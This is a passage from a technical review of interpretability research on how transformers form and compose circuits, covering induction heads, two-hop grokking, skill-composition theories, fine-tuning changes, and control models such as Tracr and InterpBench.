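The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Limited access to the preceding token had evidently been holding it back. But the change helps any mechanism that uses the preceding token, so the result doesn't show that all in-context learning depends on induction heads.

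Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations on 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task to perform, rather than on induction heads, which copy from earlier text. Many of the function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, which would be a case of one skill forming from another.

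A blocking experiment counts against a strong version of this idea. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict, meaning every token that completes a pair already present in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the blocked model only 13.3%. A control model with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out.

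The researchers then gave both fully trained models 34 tasks in which copying should not help, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. When no example contained the right answer, the blocked model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both had begun to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads formed in the blocked model too. Şahin and colleagues also recalculated Olsson and colleagues' measure using only tokens that copying can't predict, and the sudden jump disappeared even in the ordinary model. The abrupt change reported in 2022 therefore seems to have been largely the model learning to copy.

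The blocked model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so a little induction might be enough to help the other mechanism develop. A stricter version of the experiment left out 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying further. That model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks with a clear difference, again with the right answer absent from the examples. All the main results come from one training run per condition, and the accuracies are low.

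### What holds the induction circuit back

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the induction circuit delay its formation. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. One character then appeared again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could learn them only from the context. For a long time, the model chose between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

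To find the cause of the delay, the researchers supplied some of the circuit's operations from the first training step and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. The network they used has a single head in its second layer and goes through the same abrupt change.

| Operations supplied | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Previous-token head, matching, copying | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 steps |
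| Previous-token head | Matching, copying | A plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head, copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head, matching | Copying | Smooth |

Three parts therefore account for the abruptness, and each forms more or less gradually once the other two are in place. Supplying the previous-token head's attention pattern without its output made little difference. The role of copying was unexpected because researchers had often assumed that step was easy.

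Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a small model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right value. With single numbers a, b and c in place of their vectors, and 1 as the target, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times as high. Each part improves slowly while the others are low, so all three stay near their starting values for a long time and then improve together.

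On the character task, a previous-token head is of little use without matching and copying, and vice versa. This fits the second row of the first table, where the parts develop together. The finished circuit works in steps, but it did not grow out of skills the model already had. The researchers also supplied a perfect version of the part from the start, so the experiment shows that lacking the part slows learning, but not that an ordinary model would acquire it first. The same limit applies to every test that supplies a part.

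### A second step that needs its own copy of the facts

Two-hop questions, which combine two facts, give a clearer case of a component forming before the skill that uses it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts, along with some of the two-hop questions that can be built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts, never as part of a two-hop question.

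After about 14,000 steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training items correctly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the new two-hop questions right. The researchers kept training, and after roughly fifty times as many steps, the model answered new combinations of facts from the large group almost perfectly. Generalising long after fitting the training data is known as grokking. The model did not improve on combinations of the other facts, even after 2 million steps.

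Wang, Yue and colleagues tracked the circuit across checkpoints with the logit lens and activation patching. The bridge entity was visible in layer 5 throughout grokking. At first, replacing the activation that contained it hardly affected the answer, so the model had probably memorised its two-hop answers. This effect grew much larger during grokking, and the second relation also became easier to decode in layer 5. So the model could take the first step well before it used the result.

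They attribute the change to composition needing less storage than memorisation. In one of their settings, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop answers for every fact in the large group, or about 274,000 answers for 38,000 facts. Memorising all the facts and answers takes about 312,000 entries. A two-step circuit needs to store each fact at most twice, which takes 76,000 entries. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that in the long run favours the solution that needs less storage. As this account predicts, grokking happened earlier with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-hop answers to facts. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more data at the same ratio made no difference.

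The need for two copies also explains the failure on the separately learned facts. A transformer runs through its layers once. The lower layers look up the first fact, and the bridge entity is ready by layer 5. By then the computation has passed the layers that hold the first copy of the facts, so the second lookup needs another copy in the higher layers. Training creates that copy only for facts used as the second step of some training question, and the separately learned facts were never used that way.

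The repairs described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues later made to a similar transformer, support this account. Wang, Yue and colleagues also found that, by contrast, their transformers did generalise to separately learned facts when the task was to compare two entities. Neither fact in a comparison depends on the other, so the model can look up both in the same layers.

In this network, the harder skill reused an earlier one only for its first step. For the second step, the model had to store the facts again in a new place, although it could already answer every single-fact question. We don't know how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text. Such text mentions common facts in many kinds of sentence, which may lead a model to store many of them twice.

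### Skills as separate units

Some theories treat a model's abilities as a collection of units. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues assume that a model either has a unit or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently useful units first, and that their frequencies follow a power law. If the unit of rank k has the frequency

p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

then a model with the first n units has a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, the units beyond the tenth account for about 6% of all uses, and those beyond the hundredth for 0.6%. Each unit arrives suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many of them.

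This is a theory of how loss falls, and in its simplest form the units are independent. But a skill that grows out of another can't come first, however often the training text requires it. Frequency also doesn't predict the timing in the experiments above. Every sequence in Singh and colleagues' task required both matching and copying, yet adding characters delayed only matching and adding labels delayed only copying. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a minimal version of such a task that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' data, two-hop answers outnumbered single facts by seven to one, but the general ability to produce them came last. A defender of the theory could count each memorised answer as a unit, but then the units would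 no longer be the skills we want to explain.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask why models should get better at combining skills. They assume that each piece of text calls for a random handful of skills. Under this assumption, as a larger model's loss falls, it has to improve on combinations of skills as well as single ones. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion groups of five, far too many for a model to have practised each one, so success on random groups is evidence that it has learned something more general than a stored list of combinations.

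Arora and Goyal's theory depends heavily on the assumption of random mixing. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to combine some facts but could not combine others that it had learned separately. This doesn't contradict the theory, because those other facts never appeared in any combination during training. But it shows that knowing the parts is not enough when some of them are never combined in the training data. The theory also predicts only performance, and a model could match its predictions with or without reusing circuits.

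### When success rates multiply

Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image generators on simple objects that varied in properties such as shape, colour and size. The ability to produce unseen combinations appeared suddenly, which they attribute to a multiplicative dependence on the component abilities. If a task needs n sub-skills that fail independently, the probability of success is

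P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

With five equally good sub-skills, the numbers are:

| Success rate of each sub-skill | Success rate of the composite task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A researcher who tracked only the composite task would see almost no progress and then a steep rise, even if all five sub-skills improved steadily and no new circuit formed. An exam that is passed only when all five answers are right would produce the same curve, even though no answer depends on another. A sudden rise in a composite score is therefore weak evidence about circuits. Plotting the logarithm of P makes steady improvement in the parts show as steady improvement in the whole, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

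The sub-skills may not fail independently. If each of the five succeeds 50% of the time and they all fail on the same items, the composite task also succeeds 50% of the time, not 3%. The formula also assumes that the model can connect its sub-skills. When Wang, Yue and colleagues' model had fitted its training data, its accuracy on single facts was over 99%, so the formula predicts about 98% on two-hop questions, but its accuracy on new ones was at most 9.2%. That score then rose to nearly 100% while accuracy on single facts hardly changed, because a connection and a second store of facts were forming. To tell whether a composite score rose because the parts improved or because the model became able to connect them, researchers have to measure the parts separately and look inside the model at several checkpoints.

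### Checkpoints of open models

A few developers publish checkpoints from the training of full language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Task abilities and the kinds of component behind them appeared after similar numbers of training tokens in models of different sizes. Later in training, different heads could come to fill the same role while the overall algorithm stayed the same. So if the components of f's circuit are missing from a later composite circuit, the model may still be using the same algorithm with other heads.

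Li and Subramani tracked component-level circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that recur in at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Yet accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour task was near chance for most of training, so the components that recurred early on can't have been the circuits of working skills. A researcher who found them again in a later circuit might mistake general-purpose components for the remains of an earlier skill.

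The circuit for the ring-giving task developed differently. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase, its necessity was between 0.5 and 0.7. In the short final phase on selected data, it fell to between 0.09 and 0.13. The model may have changed how it does the task, or added backup routes. These measurements do not test whether one task's circuit became part of another's. To test this for the Dallas question, a researcher would need to repeat the interchange interventions on checkpoints from before and after the model learned f, g and the composite task.

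### What fine-tuning keeps

Researchers can also study how skills form during fine-tuning, which is shorter than pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues compared a Llama model with fine-tuned versions that were better at tracking which object is in which box. All the models used largely the same circuit for this task, and the fine-tuned versions improved mainly by handling information about positions better.

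Wang, Hu and colleagues object that such studies use tasks the original model can already do. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic tasks it did poorly, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers, where accuracy rose from 19% to over 90%. They extracted circuits at successive checkpoints, and in the three tasks they report in detail, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits largely by rewiring existing components.

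This revises the earlier finding for tasks a model has not yet learned, but some of the contrast comes from how components and edges are counted. A component leaves the circuit only when it has lost all its edges, so components will necessarily look more stable than edges. Some edges may also change because they lie close to the cut-off. Comparing two circuits from the same checkpoint, found with different prompts, would show how much of the change is noise.

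More drastic retraining can preserve little of the original circuit. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They compared each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges before and after retraining, using only prompts that both versions answered correctly. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the Jaccard index between the two sets of edges was 0.008 for one model and 0.032 for the other. The average depth of the important components also moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5.

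For the ring-giving task, the index was 0.193 and 0.088, and the depth hardly changed. Kong and colleagues infer that retraining keeps inherited pathways when earlier words determine the answer and reorganises them when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The depths support this inference better than the overlaps do. In one pair of models, filling a gap in a story gave an index of 0.225, higher than for the ring-giving task, even though the computation moved to much earlier layers. The researchers also emphasise that the 1,000 edges are not complete circuits.

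None of these three studies blocked an existing circuit to see whether the model then learned a harder task more slowly. Fine-tuning makes such a test practical. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B could do some additions but almost no two-step problems. A researcher could fine-tune one copy unchanged, a second with its addition circuit ablated throughout training, and a third with an equally large random set of components ablated instead. If the two-step skill develops from addition, the second copy should learn it clearly more slowly than the third.

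## Trying the tests on models whose structure is known

Researchers can check whether a test for composition gives the right result by trying it on models they have built themselves. They can't check this on a large language model answering the Dallas question, because nobody knows for certain how it gets the answer. A positive control is a model built to compose, and a good test should come out positive on it. A negative control gives the same answers without composing, so the test should come out negative. If a test comes out positive on both, a positive result on a language model isn't evidence that the model composes.

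### Programs turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that works on each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

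One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled model, an MLP block computes the middle row, and an attention head in the next layer averages it over the current and earlier positions. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, so we know where the intermediate result is and which component reads it.

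Even a compiled model may not have the structure its program suggests. Tracr merges consecutive operations that work on single positions, and MLP blocks with discrete inputs and outputs act as lookup tables. So if a researcher wrote the Dallas task as a lookup of the state followed directly by a lookup of the capital, the compiled model would contain one table from cities to capitals, which is a direct mechanism. A positive control would need an attention step between the two lookups.

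Mondorf and colleagues, who combined circuits for string operations, first tried their mask-learning method on models compiled to perform copy, echo, reverse and swap. The method found every neuron of the true circuits, with 100% faithfulness. Compiled models are a very favourable case, though, since most of their weights and activations are zero and no features overlap. The experiment also doesn't test whether comparing circuits can reveal composition, because each of the four functions is a single operation.

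### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built more realistic models with known circuits. They assign each step of a given circuit to a component of an ordinary transformer, then train the transformer so that interventions on the two have the same effect. In simplified form, the loss for a pair of inputs b and s is

loss = Loss(y, L(b)) + Loss(H(b; V←s), L(b; V←s)) + w · Loss(y, L(b; U←s))

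Here y is the correct answer for b, H is the given circuit and L is the network. V←s means that step V takes its value from a run on s. The second term trains the network to respond to such swaps as the circuit does. U is a component with no assigned step, and the third term penalises the network if swapping U changes its answer. Without this term, a network can pass every swap on the assigned components while unassigned components compute part of the answer.

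The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on RASP programs. The other follows a simplified circuit for the ring-giving task. The first step finds the position where the repeated name first occurred, the next copies the name from that position, and the last raises the logits of all names except that one. Because each step uses the previous one's result, this model can serve as a positive control for methods that trace connections.

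On 16 of the models, Gupta and colleagues compared five versions of the circuit discovery methods. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, clearly did better than learning a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two inputs, was competitive with ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did poorly. These results support using EAP-IG as a first choice. But each model performs only one task, so researchers can't use the collection to compare the circuit for f with the circuit for a composite task in the same network.

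### Networks trained on a rule with two parts

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick trained networks on tasks with a known structure, without dictating how the networks should solve them. Each task shows four items, three of which follow a rule, and the network must pick the odd one out. Every rule has two conditions. In one image task, for example, one shape must be inside another and also touch it.

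A network could learn to check each condition separately, or it could compare every image with a stored template of the whole pattern. To find out, the researchers froze the trained network and learned a mask over its weights that could judge one condition, such as "inside", whether or not the shapes touched. They then tested the resulting subnetwork on two sets of items. In the target set, the odd image fails only the "inside" condition. In the other set, it fails only the "touching" condition. Finally, they removed the subnetwork and tested what was left. For both tests, they calculated

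difference = accuracy on the target set − accuracy on the other set

If the network has a separate part for "inside", the difference should be positive for the subnetwork and negative for the network without that subnetwork. If the network instead uses one template for both conditions, both differences should be near zero.

The researchers trained three networks per task and learned three masks for every condition in each. The image networks were ResNet50 and a wider version of it, both convolutional networks. For language they used BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers, and tasks on grammatical agreement. They also tried vision transformers, but none got above 86% on any of the tasks, so they dropped them. The subnetworks always showed a clear difference. The results of removing them were more mixed:

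| Network | Task | Conditions with a significant difference after removal (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside and touching | Neither |
| ResNet50 | Inside and number of shapes | Both |
| ResNet50 | Touching and number of shapes | Touching |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and touching | Touching |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and number of shapes | Neither |
| Wide ResNet50 | Touching and number of shapes | Touching |
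| BERT-Small | Subject and verb agree | Subject |
| BERT-Small | Pronoun and antecedent agree | Both |

Controls on networks with random weights show that finding a subnetwork that can do a subtask isn't evidence that the network uses it, which makes removal the more important test. The masks found subnetworks for a single condition even in these networks, which had learned nothing. In ResNet50, the difference for subnetworks was not significantly larger after training. After removal, a random ResNet50 fell to chance on both sets of items, and a random BERT-Small often showed the reverse of the predicted pattern. On this test, the trained ResNet50s differed significantly from random ones in the same three cases as in the table, and BERT-Small differed in all four.

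The comparison with random networks slightly favours the trained ones. For each trained network and condition, the researchers tried up to 24 settings for the mask and kept the one with the largest predicted difference after removal on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search.

Lepori and colleagues also compared masks in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and number. Masks for the two conditions overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the layer. Repeated masks for "inside" had an index of at least 0.96, but those for number had only 0.13 to 0.52. The comparison between conditions used only the weights that recurred in all three masks. Because the number masks were so unstable, this restriction would lower the measured overlap even if the conditions shared some circuitry.

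Pretraining BERT-Small on text made its subnetworks more consistently separate, and the results varied less between random seeds. But two of the three pretrained models failed to learn one version of the pronoun task, reaching only about 65% accuracy. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images from the tasks had no clear benefit.

These networks often use separate parts to handle two conditions, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether the shapes touch. This counts against the view that the networks only match templates. But judging whether one shape is inside another doesn't require knowing whether they touch, so the two parts can work in parallel. The experiment therefore shows modularity rather than composition.

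### A circuit for applying new functions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a task whose steps depend on one another. They trained a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers to apply functions that the prompt defines. For example, if the prompt defines A as red and B as blue, and states that "A S B" gives "blue red", the model must work out that "B S A" gives "red blue". The trained model got 98% of new prompts right.

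The researchers used path patching and ablation to trace how the model produces the first word, "red":

1. The A in the definition "A = red" attends to the A in the question and picks up that it is third there.
2. The word "red" attends to that A and takes over "third".
3. In the worked example, "blue" attends to B and to S, and so carries the information that it comes from the third symbol.
4. The decoder's first position attends to this "blue" and takes over "third".
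5. An output head looks for a colour marked "third", finds "red" and copies it.

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B in step 1 and held steps 3 and 4 fixed. The output head's attention then moved from "red" to "blue", as predicted. This is good evidence that later steps use the result of an earlier one. The swap did not give them full control over the words the model writes, because other heads do similar work. The circuit also can't serve as an independent check on path patching or ablation, since those methods were used to find it.

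### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can also make structure visible by training models that have very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

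The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting it severely damaged that performance. The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections.

Another circuit handles code that assigns a set or a string to a variable called "current". The model must later choose between ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string. The circuit has two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the set or string appears. A head in layer 6 then uses the name to find that place and copies the type to the end of the input. As in an induction circuit, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. Gao and colleagues are less certain of this account than of the one for quotation marks.

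Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, in training and in use. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

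### A lookup table as a negative control

A negative control for the Dallas question should be a model that gives the same answers as one that composes, but looks up the capital directly in a table. The following proposed design uses the *InterpBench* training method with two different circuits.

Suppose there are 1,000 invented cities in 50 states, and each state has one capital. Both models learn to answer f (the city's state), g (the state's capital) and the composite question (the capital of the city's state). The chain model has to find the state and use it to look up the capital. The table model has to look up the capital directly from the city, and uses the state only to answer f. Neither model sees composite questions about 100 of the cities during training.

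The table model should come in two versions. In one, the tables for states and capitals are in separate components. In the other, they share an MLP block but write to different directions. The shared version is the harder case because f and the composite task then use the same block although neither is a step in the other. These are the results to expect:

| Test | Chain model | Table model, separate components | Table model, shared block |
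|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between f and the composite task | High | Low, apart from general machinery | High |
| Ablating the components that look up the state | Composite task fails | Composite task survives | Composite task fails |
| Decoding the state during the composite question | Visible | Possibly visible | Possibly visible |
| Path patching from f's circuit to g's | Large effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
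| Swapping the whole output of the component that finds the state | Capital of the new state | No change | Capital of the new state |
| Swapping only the directions for the state | Capital of the new state | No change | No change |
| Swapping with a very flexible alignment map | Matches composition | May match composition | May match composition |
| Joining the circuits of f and g | Correct, if the link between them is included | Fails | May be correct |
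| Composite questions about the 100 held-out cities | Correct | About 2%, by guessing | About 2%, by guessing |

Path patching, the narrow swap and the held-out questions should distinguish the chain model from both table models. The held-out questions also test whether the table models are valid controls, because a table model that answers them correctly must be composing somewhere.

Training many such models would give error rates for each test. Suppose a test is positive for 95% of chain models and 15% of table models. If composition was as likely as not beforehand, a positive result raises its probability to

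0.95 / (0.95 + 0.15) = 86%

If the test were also positive for 80% of table models, the probability would rise to only 54%.

In a simpler negative control, the network trains normally, but each city has a random answer to the composite question. Knowing the state then doesn't help, so the model has to store the answers one by one. This control suits experiments on training, because blocking the lookup of states shouldn't delay the composite task unless the blocked components also read the city's name. It is too easy a test for swaps, because the model never learns the answers that composition predicts.

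The transformer that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on two-hop questions may be a natural negative control. Early in training, it answered familiar questions even though the bridge entity hardly affected its answers. But the evidence that it was not composing comes from activation patching, so the model can't be used to validate activation patching independently.

### How far results on clean models carry over

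A test's error rates on artificial models may poorly predict its error rates on large language models. In a large model, thousands of features may share the same directions, several routes may lead to the same answer, and the same component may contribute to many tasks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models in *InterpBench* have too few features to show superposition.

Even small models can learn messier circuits than expected when nobody imposes a circuit on them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes five-layer transformers trained on a two-step version of induction. In one of them, a search found the four units that the standard account predicts and three more that raised accuracy. These extra units are directions within the model, so a search over whole attention heads would miss them. A test that works on a simple chain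 of units may therefore give the wrong result when extra units like these are present.

The objection is weaker against negative results. If a test can't distinguish a chain from a table in a small model without superposition, we have no reason to trust it in a large one, though a test that works on the small model may still fail on the large one.

Researchers can also make the controls gradually harder. Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model by training a matrix that maps its residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The compressed models drop unnecessary features and store less important ones in superposition. A researcher could compress the chain and table models in the same way and record the level of compression at which each test begins to fail.

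There is some evidence that findings from clean models apply to dense ones. In one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues studied, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

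In another experiment, they trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These experiments involved small models and single features, so they don't show that a multi-step circuit in a sparse model has a counterpart in a large language model.
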